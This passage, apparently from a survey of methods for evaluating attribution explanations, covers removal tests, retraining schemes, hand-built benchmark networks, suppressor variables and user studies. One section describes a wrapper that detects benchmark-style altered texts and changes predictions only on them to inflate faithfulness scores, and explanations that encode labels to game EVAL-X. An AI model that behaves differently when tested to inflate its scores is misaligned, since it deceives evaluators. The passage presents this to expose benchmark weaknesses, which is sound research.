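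The result about noise needs a correction. As printed, it uses noise between 0 and 1, which raises each feature by 0.5 on average. In the three-feature model, this raises the output and gives the gradient's order an average deletion area of 24.75, the worst of any order. The claim holds if the change lowers every feature by the same average amount, as in the table. The correction changes which order scores best under noise between 0 and 1, but the best order still depends on how features are removed.

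### Rankings on real image networks

Picard and colleagues then tested ResNet50, a widely used image network, on more than 2,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. They scored over 15 attribution methods by deletion and repeated the test with different replacements for the deleted pixels. The replacements included added noise, a single value such as black or the mean colour, local changes such as shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that kept only part of its frequency content. The ranking of the methods varied greatly with the replacement. Deletion was just as unstable on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

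Insertion looked much better on ResNet50, where its rankings were far more stable across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations. To find out why, the team measured how unusual each partly restored image was, using its distance from the nearest known example in the network's internal activations. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the data the network was trained on, while most of the deletion score came from more normal images.

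They argue that the rankings are stable because insertion starts with an image that makes little sense to the network, whichever replacement fills it. The methods that get the network out of this state in the fewest steps do best, so the same methods keep scoring highest. The measurements fit this explanation, but they show only where the score arises, not why the rankings agree. Either way, the stability is poor evidence that the ranking is right, because the score depends mostly on how the network handles strange images.

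Other researchers had proposed symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, to make rankings less dependent on the replacement. Picard and colleagues computed it for 12 methods and 10 replacements, and the rankings still depended on the replacement. They think the earlier tests looked stable because they included only replacements that remove little information.

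### Removing information without making strange images

A good replacement should remove the information in a region and leave an image that the network can process normally. Picard and colleagues measured how much information a replacement removed by how far the network's raw class scores fell. Existing replacements that removed more information also pushed images further out of distribution. Most existing replacements were also not neutral, because the network usually still predicted some class with confidence when an image consisted entirely of replacement values.

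A generative model could fill the gap with realistic content, but that content can restore the evidence the test is meant to remove. Suppose a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation would rank the snow highest, so the test would remove it. The generative model would then fill the gap with new snow, the output would hardly change, and the faithful explanation would get a bad score. If the test then removed the dog, the generative model might fill that gap with snow too, adding more of the evidence the network uses.

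The team proposes its own replacement image, optimized separately for each network. The optimizer brings the activations just before the network's final layer as close to zero as possible, so that this layer receives almost no information. It fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the data set's average and adjusts only how the frequencies line up, which keeps the image closer to a natural one. The resulting image removed information more effectively than existing replacements that stayed equally close to the training data.

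This is an improvement, but the optimizer may not find the best image, and each network needs its own image. Even if a full image produces no activations, pieces of it may not stay neutral when the test pastes them into a photograph, because the joins create new edges. The argument for the proposal is that it balances the two properties better, which does not establish that the resulting rankings are correct.

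### Retraining the model after removal

An older fix is to train a new model on the altered images instead of changing how removed pixels are replaced. Accuracy can fall after removal either because the model has lost information it needed or because it handles images full of blank pixels badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that blank pixels alone can cause a large drop. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, which cut the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained a lot of useful information.

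Their method, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", therefore trains a new network from scratch for each test, after replacing the share of pixels that the explanation method ranks highest in every training and test image. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the explanation method. The team first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the uninformative features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until the test had removed all 12 uninformative features.

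On three large image collections, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than a random ranking or an edge detector, which does not use the model. Two methods that combine explanations of noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. The full study trained five networks on each of 540 altered data sets, or 2,700 networks, which is more than most research groups can afford.

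The main objection to ROAR is that it does not test the model that the explanation describes. Suppose the newsgroup classifier relies on "Posting", although "Host" would predict the class equally well. An explanation that highlights "Posting" is then correct. But if we delete "Posting" and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use "Host", so its accuracy stays high and the correct explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundancy problem. They suggest measuring accuracy at many levels of removal, because a sudden drop would show when the last redundant feature was removed.

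Popular methods may also have scored no better than random for a more specific reason. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, which leaves features with negative scores in place. Part of a bird can have a negative score for "kite" because it is even stronger evidence for another species, yet a retrained network can still use it to recognize kites. In their example, removing the features with the largest scores of either sign left accuracy 6% lower than random removal did.

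Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead and retraining only the network's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. In small tests on three data sets, it consistently ranked integrated gradients above SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, which they take as a good sign because theory led them to expect that order. But they also filled the removed pixels with the value that integrated gradients uses as its starting point, and such a match can help a method, as the linear example shows. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top features and found that it barely separated the methods.

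### Filling the gaps less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that retraining can also mislead because the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. Suppose a network must predict whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation highlights the object, and the test blanks it out. The retrained network can then predict the side from the position of the blank area, so accuracy does not fall and the good explanation gets a bad score.

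One experiment tested how much this matters in practice by training a network on masks alone, with no pixel values, from images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Their repair, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed area hard to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognize the filled pixels by their smoothness.

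Rong and colleagues checked whether removing the most important pixels first ranks eight attribution methods similarly to removing the least important first. With a fixed replacement colour and retraining, the two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.01). With the new filling, the rank correlation was 0.61. Retraining also made much less difference with the new filling, and rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the removal order. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts computing time to under 1% of ROAR's.

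But consistency is weaker than correctness, and both ROAR and ROAD seem to give smooth maps better scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random rankings, which used no information about the model, on photographs of birds. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle |
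|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

In ROAR, lower accuracy is better, so the random rectangle looks like a much better explanation than the random pixels. This happens because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole bird hidden by a rectangle.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several attribution methods, along with some maps that do not depend on the model. Blurring gave a better ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and a better ROAD score in 78 of 81, although some of the differences were small. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it may remove noise and make the information already in a map easier to use, so these results alone do not prove that the tests are wrong. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it contains no information about the model.

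### Training the model to expect gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a new network for every explanation method. It fine-tunes the original model once on inputs with random parts removed, so that incomplete inputs resemble its training data. The removed parts are chosen without using any explanation, so they cannot leak what an explanation has found. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked features instead of all of them, and never a larger share of the input than was removed during fine-tuning. A companion test removes low-ranked features in the same way, which should change the output little.

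To check F-Fidelity, the team needed explanations whose correct ranking they already knew, so they took an explanation from an established method and made worse versions by adding increasing amounts of noise. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The next table shows rank correlations for the test that removes top-ranked features, on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. A correlation of −1 is a perfect result, and +1 means the test ranked the versions exactly backwards.

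| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Limited random removal, no extra training | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

Plain removal and ROAR mostly ranked the noisier versions of Grad-CAM higher. F-Fidelity tended to rank the less noisy versions higher, as it should, but still made mistakes. In many other experiments, including most of those on text, limited random removal did just as well without extra training. The extra training clearly helped on a data set about boiler faults, where the correlation for removing low-ranked features rose from 0.53 to 0.86 (+1 is perfect).

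Like ROAR, F-Fidelity computes its scores on a modified model. It changes the model less than ROAR does, but the extra training could still teach the model to rely on other features when its usual ones are missing. Noisy copies of a single map are also an easy case, because a test could rank them perfectly and still be biased when comparing Grad-CAM with integrated gradients.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids testing a different model from the one people will use by training that model to handle missing text. The paper fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model, on partly masked text, with no loss of performance on 16 data sets. This works for developers who plan ahead, but it cannot help an auditor who has to explain someone else's finished model.

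### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can have little to do with a model's normal behaviour. They put a text classifier in a wrapper with a second model, the case detector, which recognizes whether an input is an ordinary text, only the words an explanation highlights, or a text without those words. This is easy because texts with words removed do not read like ordinary ones.

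The wrapper returns the original classifier's prediction for ordinary texts and changes it only for the cut-up texts that the benchmark uses. When given only the highlighted words, it assigns 100% confidence to the label, which maximizes sufficiency. When given a text without its highlighted words, it assigns 0% confidence to that label, which maximizes comprehensiveness. Users who enter ordinary texts therefore see the same predictions as before, and typically the same explanations.

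On a data set of film reviews, the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention (the weights a language model gives to other words as it processes each word) rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's accuracy score stayed at 92.4. Comprehensiveness can be at most the original confidence $c$, and sufficiency at most $1 - c$, so their sum cannot exceed 1. On the film reviews, the wrapper raised the average sum from 0.14 to 0.78. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME's sum rose from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00.

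Even randomly highlighted words reached a sum of 0.77 with the wrapper, while the highest sum for a real method without it was 0.37, for LIME on the film reviews. The paper gives the same random-highlighting scores for both data sets, so one set may be a copying error, but the wrapper has a large effect for every method.

A benchmark can block this trick by supplying the models itself, but the underlying weakness remains. Ordinary training does not optimize a model's behavior on texts with words removed, so the same explanation can, by accident, get very different scores on two classifiers that agree on every real review.

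Training a model on randomly masked texts makes masked inputs more familiar, but explanations can still score well by merely encoding the label. For example, a method could highlight a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. EVAL-X, which scores highlighted words with a separate model trained this way, was meant to catch such explanations, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that got the best possible EVAL-X scores.

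### What a removal score can support

A removal score can support a claim about a specific alteration, such as "Blacking out pixels in Grad-CAM's order lowers this network's score for 'goldfish' faster than blacking them out at random." This is a claim about the network that people can check without agreeing on a definition of importance. Such claims matter most when the alteration happens in real use. For example, a hospital may train its model on patient records that often lack a blood test. Replacing a result with the usual "missing" marker then creates an input like those in the training data, and the change in output shows how the model's output would differ if the test were not done.

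Concluding from this that Grad-CAM is more faithful requires much more evidence. The ranking should at least hold across several replacement values that remove information in different ways, and Grad-CAM should beat both scattered random pixels and random rectangles. Benchmark builders should choose the replacement values before seeing any results and report the results for each value separately, because an average can hide a complete reversal like the one in the three-feature model.

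Deletion and insertion cannot measure some properties of an explanation, however carefully the benchmark is built. Both use only the order of the features, so the scores 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 get the same result, even though the second set gives the top feature far more importance. In the OR model from the previous section, where the features are redundant, the outputs are 1, 1, 0 whichever feature is removed first, so deletion cannot distinguish an explanation that credits only one feature from one that credits both equally.

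A very good score can even be a warning sign. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024), who searched directly for the removal order that maximizes the drop in output. Such a search can beat real explanation methods on the deletion test by finding the alterations that most disrupt the model's output, without showing how the model handles a normal input.

A removal test works well for the newsgroup classifier if it deletes the whole header at once. People read and forward messages without headers, so the shortened post is a realistic input. Deleting "Posting" and "Host" together also prevents the classifier from using one word in place of the other.

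## Building test cases whose right answer is known

Removal tests score an explanation by how a model's output changes when someone alters its input. In a known-answer test, the builders set up the model or the data so that they know the correct explanation before they run any method. They can do this in three ways, each of which rests on an assumption: use a model simple enough to read, set a network's weights by hand, or train a network on generated data in which only certain features carry information about the label.

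| Approach | What the builders know | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The full formula | That every method should report the same part of the formula |
| Hand-built network | Every weight and the rule it follows | A way of dividing credit, and some likeness to trained networks |
| Controlled data | Which features carry information about the label | That the trained network uses those features and no others |

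### Reading the answer from a simple model

Logistic regression is a common choice of readable model. It multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a coefficient $w_i$, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability $p$. OpenXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues released in 2022, includes a test that treats the coefficients as the reference answer. The test compares each explanation with the coefficients using the agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues, such as the share of top features in common.

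The model certainly uses these coefficients, but they favour one kind of method. The gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,w_i$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradient always has the same order and signs as the coefficients, which guarantees it a perfect score on those measures. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, which can change the order. In the linear model of the two investments, it reverses the order, so its rank correlation with the coefficients is −1 even though the values it assigns to the features are correct.

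A fairer reference is the exact value of the quantity the method is meant to compute. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) obtain this value even for models that people can't interpret. They generate tabular data from known distributions, so they can calculate the exact distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. They use this to compute exact Shapley values, which can be compared with a method's scores. If the method is meant to estimate those same Shapley values, any gap is an estimation error.

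### Building the network by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small networks that each show a single behaviour, much as a unit test checks a single function. Each network comes with artificial data on which it is perfectly accurate. In one network, a flag can cancel the effect of a number. In another, a flag decides how much weight a number gets. They ran several attribution methods on 1,000 cases per network and repeated this five times. The table gives the mean squared error against the reference scores, so 0 is perfect.

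| Behaviour | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Flag cancels a number | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| Flag changes a weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
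| OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

Lee and colleagues explain that the gradient methods fail when a flag cancels a number because the flag pushes units inside the network into a region where the gradient is zero. Neither the flag nor the number then gets any credit. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between 0.355 and 0.010 on AND and OR probably reflects poor estimation by KernelSHAP rather than a different definition of importance.

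Other errors depend on how the builders chose to divide credit. Suppose a number is multiplied by 2 when a flag is off and by 5 when it is on. If the number is 3 and the flag is on, the output is 15. The reference removes the number first, which takes the output to 0, and then the flag, which changes nothing, so the number gets 15 and the flag gets 0. Shapley values average over both orders. If the number is added first, it contributes 6 and the flag contributes 9. If the flag is added first, it contributes 0 and the number contributes 15. The averages are 10.5 for the number and 4.5 for the flag, so this benchmark would count correctly computed Shapley values as errors.

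The test for zero values has a more basic problem. Lee and colleagues motivate it with a heart rate of 0, which matters a great deal and should get a non-zero score. But their published reference is the change in output when a feature is set to zero, and setting a zero to zero changes nothing, so the reference score for a heart rate of 0 is 0. Integrated gradients starting from zero also gives 0, so it counts as perfect despite making the mistake the test was meant to catch. Gradient times input gives 0 here too, so its large error must come from features with other values.

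Hand-built networks can also classify images. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set the weights of a convolutional network so that its early layers detect small patterns and its later layers apply logical rules about where the patterns appear. One class requires a pattern in a particular place, another requires it in exactly one of two places, and a third requires it to be absent from four places.

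They ran 14 methods and found failures with each kind of rule. When an image contained extra copies of a pattern in places that the rule ignores, Grad-CAM highlighted them all, because it combines the grids of the last convolutional layer and the network discards the irrelevant copies only after that layer. For the "exactly one" rule, the team wanted an explanation to show both the pattern that was present and the place where it had to be missing. Only DeconvNet (a variant of the gradient), KernelSHAP and LIME partly did this. No method fully explained a class that depended on a pattern being absent.

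Brandt and colleagues' overall score runs from 0 to 1 and takes signs into account. Integrated gradients scored 0.94, gradient times input 0.90, Grad-CAM 0.46 and LIME 0.41. SmoothGrad's precision was 0.70 on pixels that raised the class score and 0.47 on pixels that lowered it. The team notes that integrated gradients had an advantage because its black starting image suits classes that require a pattern to be present.

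This reference also depends on a choice about how to assign credit, and even knowing every weight in a network doesn't determine which choice is right. Here, each input to an AND rule gets full credit, while the active inputs to an OR rule share it. For the AND and OR models described earlier, with both features at 1, each feature scores 1 under AND and one half under OR. Occlusion matches only the AND scores, and Shapley values match only the OR scores.

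*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) extends the framework with hand-built vision transformers. It reports the same kinds of failure: explanation methods highlight every copy of a pattern, misrepresent non-linear rules and miss the role of absent features. The methods' accuracy again differed between pixels that raised the output and pixels that lowered it.

### What a trained network has learned

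When benchmark builders control only the data, they know which features could help a network, but not which ones it uses. XAI-Units illustrates this with pictures of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every object appears equally often on every background, so the background doesn't help predict the label. In the imbalanced version, some objects appear more often on certain backgrounds.

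Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks on both versions and ran gradient times input, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a starting input. The object received 94% to 96% of the attribution on balanced images, but only 50% to 53% on imbalanced images. If the network trained on imbalanced images relied on the background, as the team believes, this lower share is correct. That network also had higher test accuracy, 92.5% compared with 86.2%, so good accuracy does not show that a network uses the intended feature.

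The results for vision transformers are harder to interpret. Even with balanced backgrounds, only 68% to 71% of the attribution fell on the object. Lee and colleagues suspect that the architecture is responsible, because a transformer can draw on any part of an image. But the explanation methods could also be wrong, and the scores are consistent with either cause.

Builders can test the network itself instead of inferring its behaviour from the explanations. They can place the same object on many backgrounds and record whether the output changes, then keep the background and swap the object. If the output changes with the object but not with the background, this is good evidence that the network uses the object. The test does not show which part of the object matters, because a network could recognize a dinosaur from its tail alone.

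### The suppressor problem

A well-trained network may also have good reason to use a feature that tells it nothing about the label. Suppose the target is $z$, and $d$ is noise that is independent of it. The model receives two features:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best linear model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$. The weight of $x_2$ is −1, although $x_2$ is independent of the target. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it helps a model remove unwanted variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure varies with age, so a model can use age to correct for this variation.

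If $z$ and $d$ follow the same distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the value of each feature is easy to calculate:

| Features available | Best linear prediction of $z$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Feature two only | 0 | 1 |
| Feature one only | $x_1/2$ | 1/2 |
| Both | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 |

Feature two is useless alone but removes all the remaining error when feature one is also available. If $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, the features are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for feature one and −1 for feature two. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all with zero as the replacement value, give 3 and −2. So does SHAP if it fills in unknown features independently.

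SHAP can instead use the expected output given the known features, but the suppressor still gets a nonzero score. If we know only that feature one is 3, the best guess for $z$ is 1.5, because $z$ and $d$ contribute equally on average, and the expected output is also 1.5. Learning feature two then changes the expected output to 1. If we learn feature two first, the expected output does not change. SHAP averages the two changes, −0.5 and 0, so feature two gets a score of −0.25. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives results of this kind for several popular methods.

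The weights can be even more misleading when the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Let the noise in feature one have standard deviation $s_1$, feature two have standard deviation $s_2$, and their correlation be $c$. In the best linear model, the ratio of feature two's weight to feature one's weight is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With $c = 0.5$, $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 0.5$, the ratio is −2, so the feature with no information about the target gets a weight twice as large in absolute value as the feature that has some.

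### Is credit for a suppressor an error?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming, Benedict Clark and their colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They regard this as a minimum requirement for many common uses of explanations. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that age predicts the disease, or may reject a sound model because age is irrelevant to the disease. In hiring, a high score for a protected attribute might mean that the model exploits it, or uses it to remove the attribute's influence from another feature.

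Others define the right answer by what the model does. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, want an explanation to show what influences the prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. By this standard, feature two's score is justified, because mistyping its value as 3 instead of 2 changes the output from 1 to 0. An auditor relying on an explanation that gave feature two no credit would miss this.

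The two sides consider different changes. If only feature two rises by 1, the output falls by 1. If the noise $d$ rises by 1, both features rise and the output stays the same. An attribution to feature two therefore describes the model correctly but is wrong about what predicts the target. Haufe's group accepts that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but argues that this information is not enough for people's purposes.

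A benchmark can reasonably penalize methods for crediting suppressors if it is meant to test for associations in the data, such as which genes are associated with a disease. Methods then need information about the data as well as the model. One such method, Pattern, relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the example, the output is $z$, which is uncorrelated with feature two, so that feature scores zero. But if the benchmark is meant to test whether the model's output depends on a feature, Pattern gives the wrong answer and the gradient gives the right one.

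### Testing on planted shapes

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image problems around the association standard. They planted tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, in noisy pictures. In the simplest problem, a network has to tell a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right. In a second problem, the shapes move and rotate, and in a third, they multiply the background instead of adding to it. The fourth uses an "exactly one" rule, in which every image contains both shapes and the class depends on whether they change the brightness in the same direction. Each problem comes with three types of background, which makes 12 data sets.

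The reference answer is the set of pixels that the shapes occupy. One type of background is smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. A network can then use a pixel just outside a shape to estimate the noise inside it and subtract it, which makes the outside pixel a suppressor. The 16 attribution methods tested often highlighted such pixels. On some of the problems, an edge detector that does not use the network scored higher than most of the methods.

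The edge detector's result should be interpreted cautiously because the reference consists of shapes, which edge detectors are good at finding. The result shows that a map can score well without containing any information about the network, but not whether the real methods misrepresented the network or correctly reported its use of the background.

*EXACT*, a prototype platform from Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), turns these problems into public challenges. Researchers upload the code for a method, and the platform scores it on unseen test images and adds it to a leaderboard. The plans also include brain scans of healthy adults with artificial lesions added to the images, where a network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones.

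A network might use only part of a planted shape, such as identifying a T from one of its four blocks. An explanation that highlights only that block would be correct, but a score that requires the whole shape would penalize it. One of the platform's metrics avoids this problem by measuring the share of total attribution that falls anywhere on the planted pixels, so the single-block explanation gets a perfect score.

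This metric still assumes that the network uses nothing outside the shape. Clark and colleagues say that a network should ideally learn only the planted patterns, but they infer from the explanations that networks in practice also use suppressors. That inference is circular if the aim is to judge whether explanations match the model, because it relies on the explanations being tested. Changing the background pixels and recording the output would give better evidence.

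### Measuring the answer on the trained network

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, builds this kind of check into the data. Its images show artificial birds with removable parts, such as beaks, wings, tails and feet, and particular combinations of parts define 50 classes. The software obtains the reference answer through occlusion with a realistic replacement. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who base their own framework on FunnyBirds, it removes a part, draws the background that was behind it, and records how far the network's output falls.

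The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble those the network was trained on. This removes a major weakness of ordinary removal tests. Builders also measure the effect of each part on this network, so they don't have to assume that it uses every part that defines a class. They still assume that removing one part at a time is the right way to measure importance. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough for the network to recognize a bird, both get a score of zero, as in the OR model.

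Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this design in September 2026. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three classes that differed from others only in colour. They also converted each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from its centre to successive points on its outline, so that removing a wing changes part of the series. Their third data set is tabular, with three features. The next table gives the average similarity between explanations and reference answers for six of the methods, where 1 is a perfect match.

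| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | Not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | Not tested | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | Not tested | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | Not tested |

KernelSHAP failed almost completely on the time series. The researchers suggest it failed because it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, although neighbouring steps are closely related.

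On silhouettes, none of the methods came close to the reference, but the differences between them mean little. The scores of the three gradient-based methods have standard deviations of about 0.43, larger than their averages. The reference also gives every pixel in a part the same score, so a map that marks only the edge of a wing cannot match it. A second metric checks whether a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. It reverses the result for LIME, ranking it first at 0.93, while the gradient scores 0.50, no better than chance. LIME has an advantage here because the software first divides the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background.

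The gradient scores almost perfectly on the table mostly because of the test's design. To remove a feature, the researchers lower it by 0.01 and record the change in output, which for such a small step is almost exactly 0.01 times the gradient. Integrated gradients starts from zero, so it measures something else.

The formula behind the labels shows how much this matters. It labels a case positive if

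$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big) + 0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big) + 0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big) > 0.6$$

For the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is about 0.77. Lowering the first feature by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat at its peak, while lowering the second by one step reduces it by 0.0028. Setting the first feature to zero reduces the sum by 0.5, and setting the second to zero reduces it by 0.18. The first feature is therefore almost irrelevant when measured by small steps, but the most important when measured by setting features to zero.

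### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to constructed cases is that a method can succeed on them and still fail on a large trained model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they trained ordinary networks on the same data they used for their hand-built ones. Some errors were larger on the trained networks and others were smaller, which supports the objection. When a flag changed a number's weight, integrated gradients had no error on the hand-built network but an error of 0.084 on the trained one. Part of this difference may come from the reference answer, since the trained network did not learn the intended rule perfectly.

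Other failures shrank after training. When a flag cancelled a number, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained network spread the behaviour over many units, so fewer of the relevant gradients were zero. For the OR rule, the error of gradient times input fell from 3.287 to 0.066, which suggests that most of the original error came from how the team had set the weights by hand.

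A method that succeeds on one constructed case does not even reliably succeed on another. Integrated gradients ranked first on the image classifier that Brandt and colleagues built by hand, but scored only 0.38 on the silhouettes. It was also the worst of five methods on a language model that Lee and colleagues had trained to respond to a rare word. These scores are not directly comparable because the references differ, but a developer who had tested the method only on the first classifier would have been far too optimistic about its performance on the other cases.

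The usual reply is that failure on an easy case is still informative. *Explainable AI needs formalization* says that such benchmarks can only partly validate a method but can reveal failures and provide counterexamples. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a developer's claim that a method always shows what a model relies on. Simple cases can also expose software faults, such as the one Lee and colleagues found in a popular library's version of DeepLIFT.

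How much a failure matters for large models depends on its cause. The OR result for gradient times input is weak evidence, because the problem nearly disappeared when the team trained a network on the same data. Grad-CAM's problem with extra copies is more serious, because it comes from combining the grids before later layers take position into account. The same problem can occur in any network that distinguishes positions after its last convolutional layer. Evaluators can test a large network for it by adding a second copy of an object to a photograph where it does not change the output. If Grad-CAM highlights both copies equally, it has the same problem on that network.

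## Testing whether explanations help people predict a model or find its faults

An explanation can match a model exactly and still be useless to the person reading it. Removal tests and known-answer tests cannot detect this, because they score only the explanation. Researchers can test for it by giving people a task that requires some understanding of the model and measuring whether an explanation improves their performance. In most of these experiments, people either predict what the model will do or try to find something wrong with it.

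### The tasks and their control groups

In forward simulation, the usual prediction task, participants study examples of a model's behaviour and then predict its outputs for new inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses a variant called counterfactual simulation. Participants see one input with its output and explanation, then predict what the model would do if the input changed. For the newsgroup classifier, they might predict its answer for the same post without the header.

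In fault-finding tasks, participants judge whether a prediction is wrong, decide whether a model is fit for use, or work out what triggers an error.

Both kinds of task need a comparison condition in which participants don't see the explanation. Suppose participants with heat maps predict a network's labels correctly 80% of the time. They may be recognizing the object in each photograph and assuming that the network does too. If so, people without heat maps would also reach 80%. Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing test images so that the network gets half of them wrong, which means that someone who only names the object scores 50%.

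An experiment can test the same people with and without explanations, or it can test separate groups. Testing the same people takes fewer participants because it removes differences in ability, but people improve with practice. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticize earlier experiments in which participants always saw the images without explanations first, because practice alone could account for the improvement. Letting half of the participants start with the explanations only partly solves this, because they will remember what they learned from the explanations when tested without them. Random assignment to separate groups is safer when the task involves learning. Some studies still use before-and-after designs, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* by Hong and Roth (2026).

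Experiments benefit from a control group that sees maps containing no information about the model. If this group improves too, the real maps may have helped only by making people look harder at the images. Experimenters also have to prevent the explanation from giving away the answer. If explanations encoded labels as full stops and commas, as in the earlier example, people could predict every label without understanding the classifier. Colin and colleagues avoid this by showing explanations only during participants' training, so participants have to learn something that carries over to new images.

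### Predicting a model's outputs

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed their screening. They used three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves based on the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet network often confuses. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the images were ones the network had misclassified.

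Each participant went through three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. The researchers divided a group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped. The table gives the underlying accuracies, averaged over the three rounds, for groups of about 30 people.

| What participants saw in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
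|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
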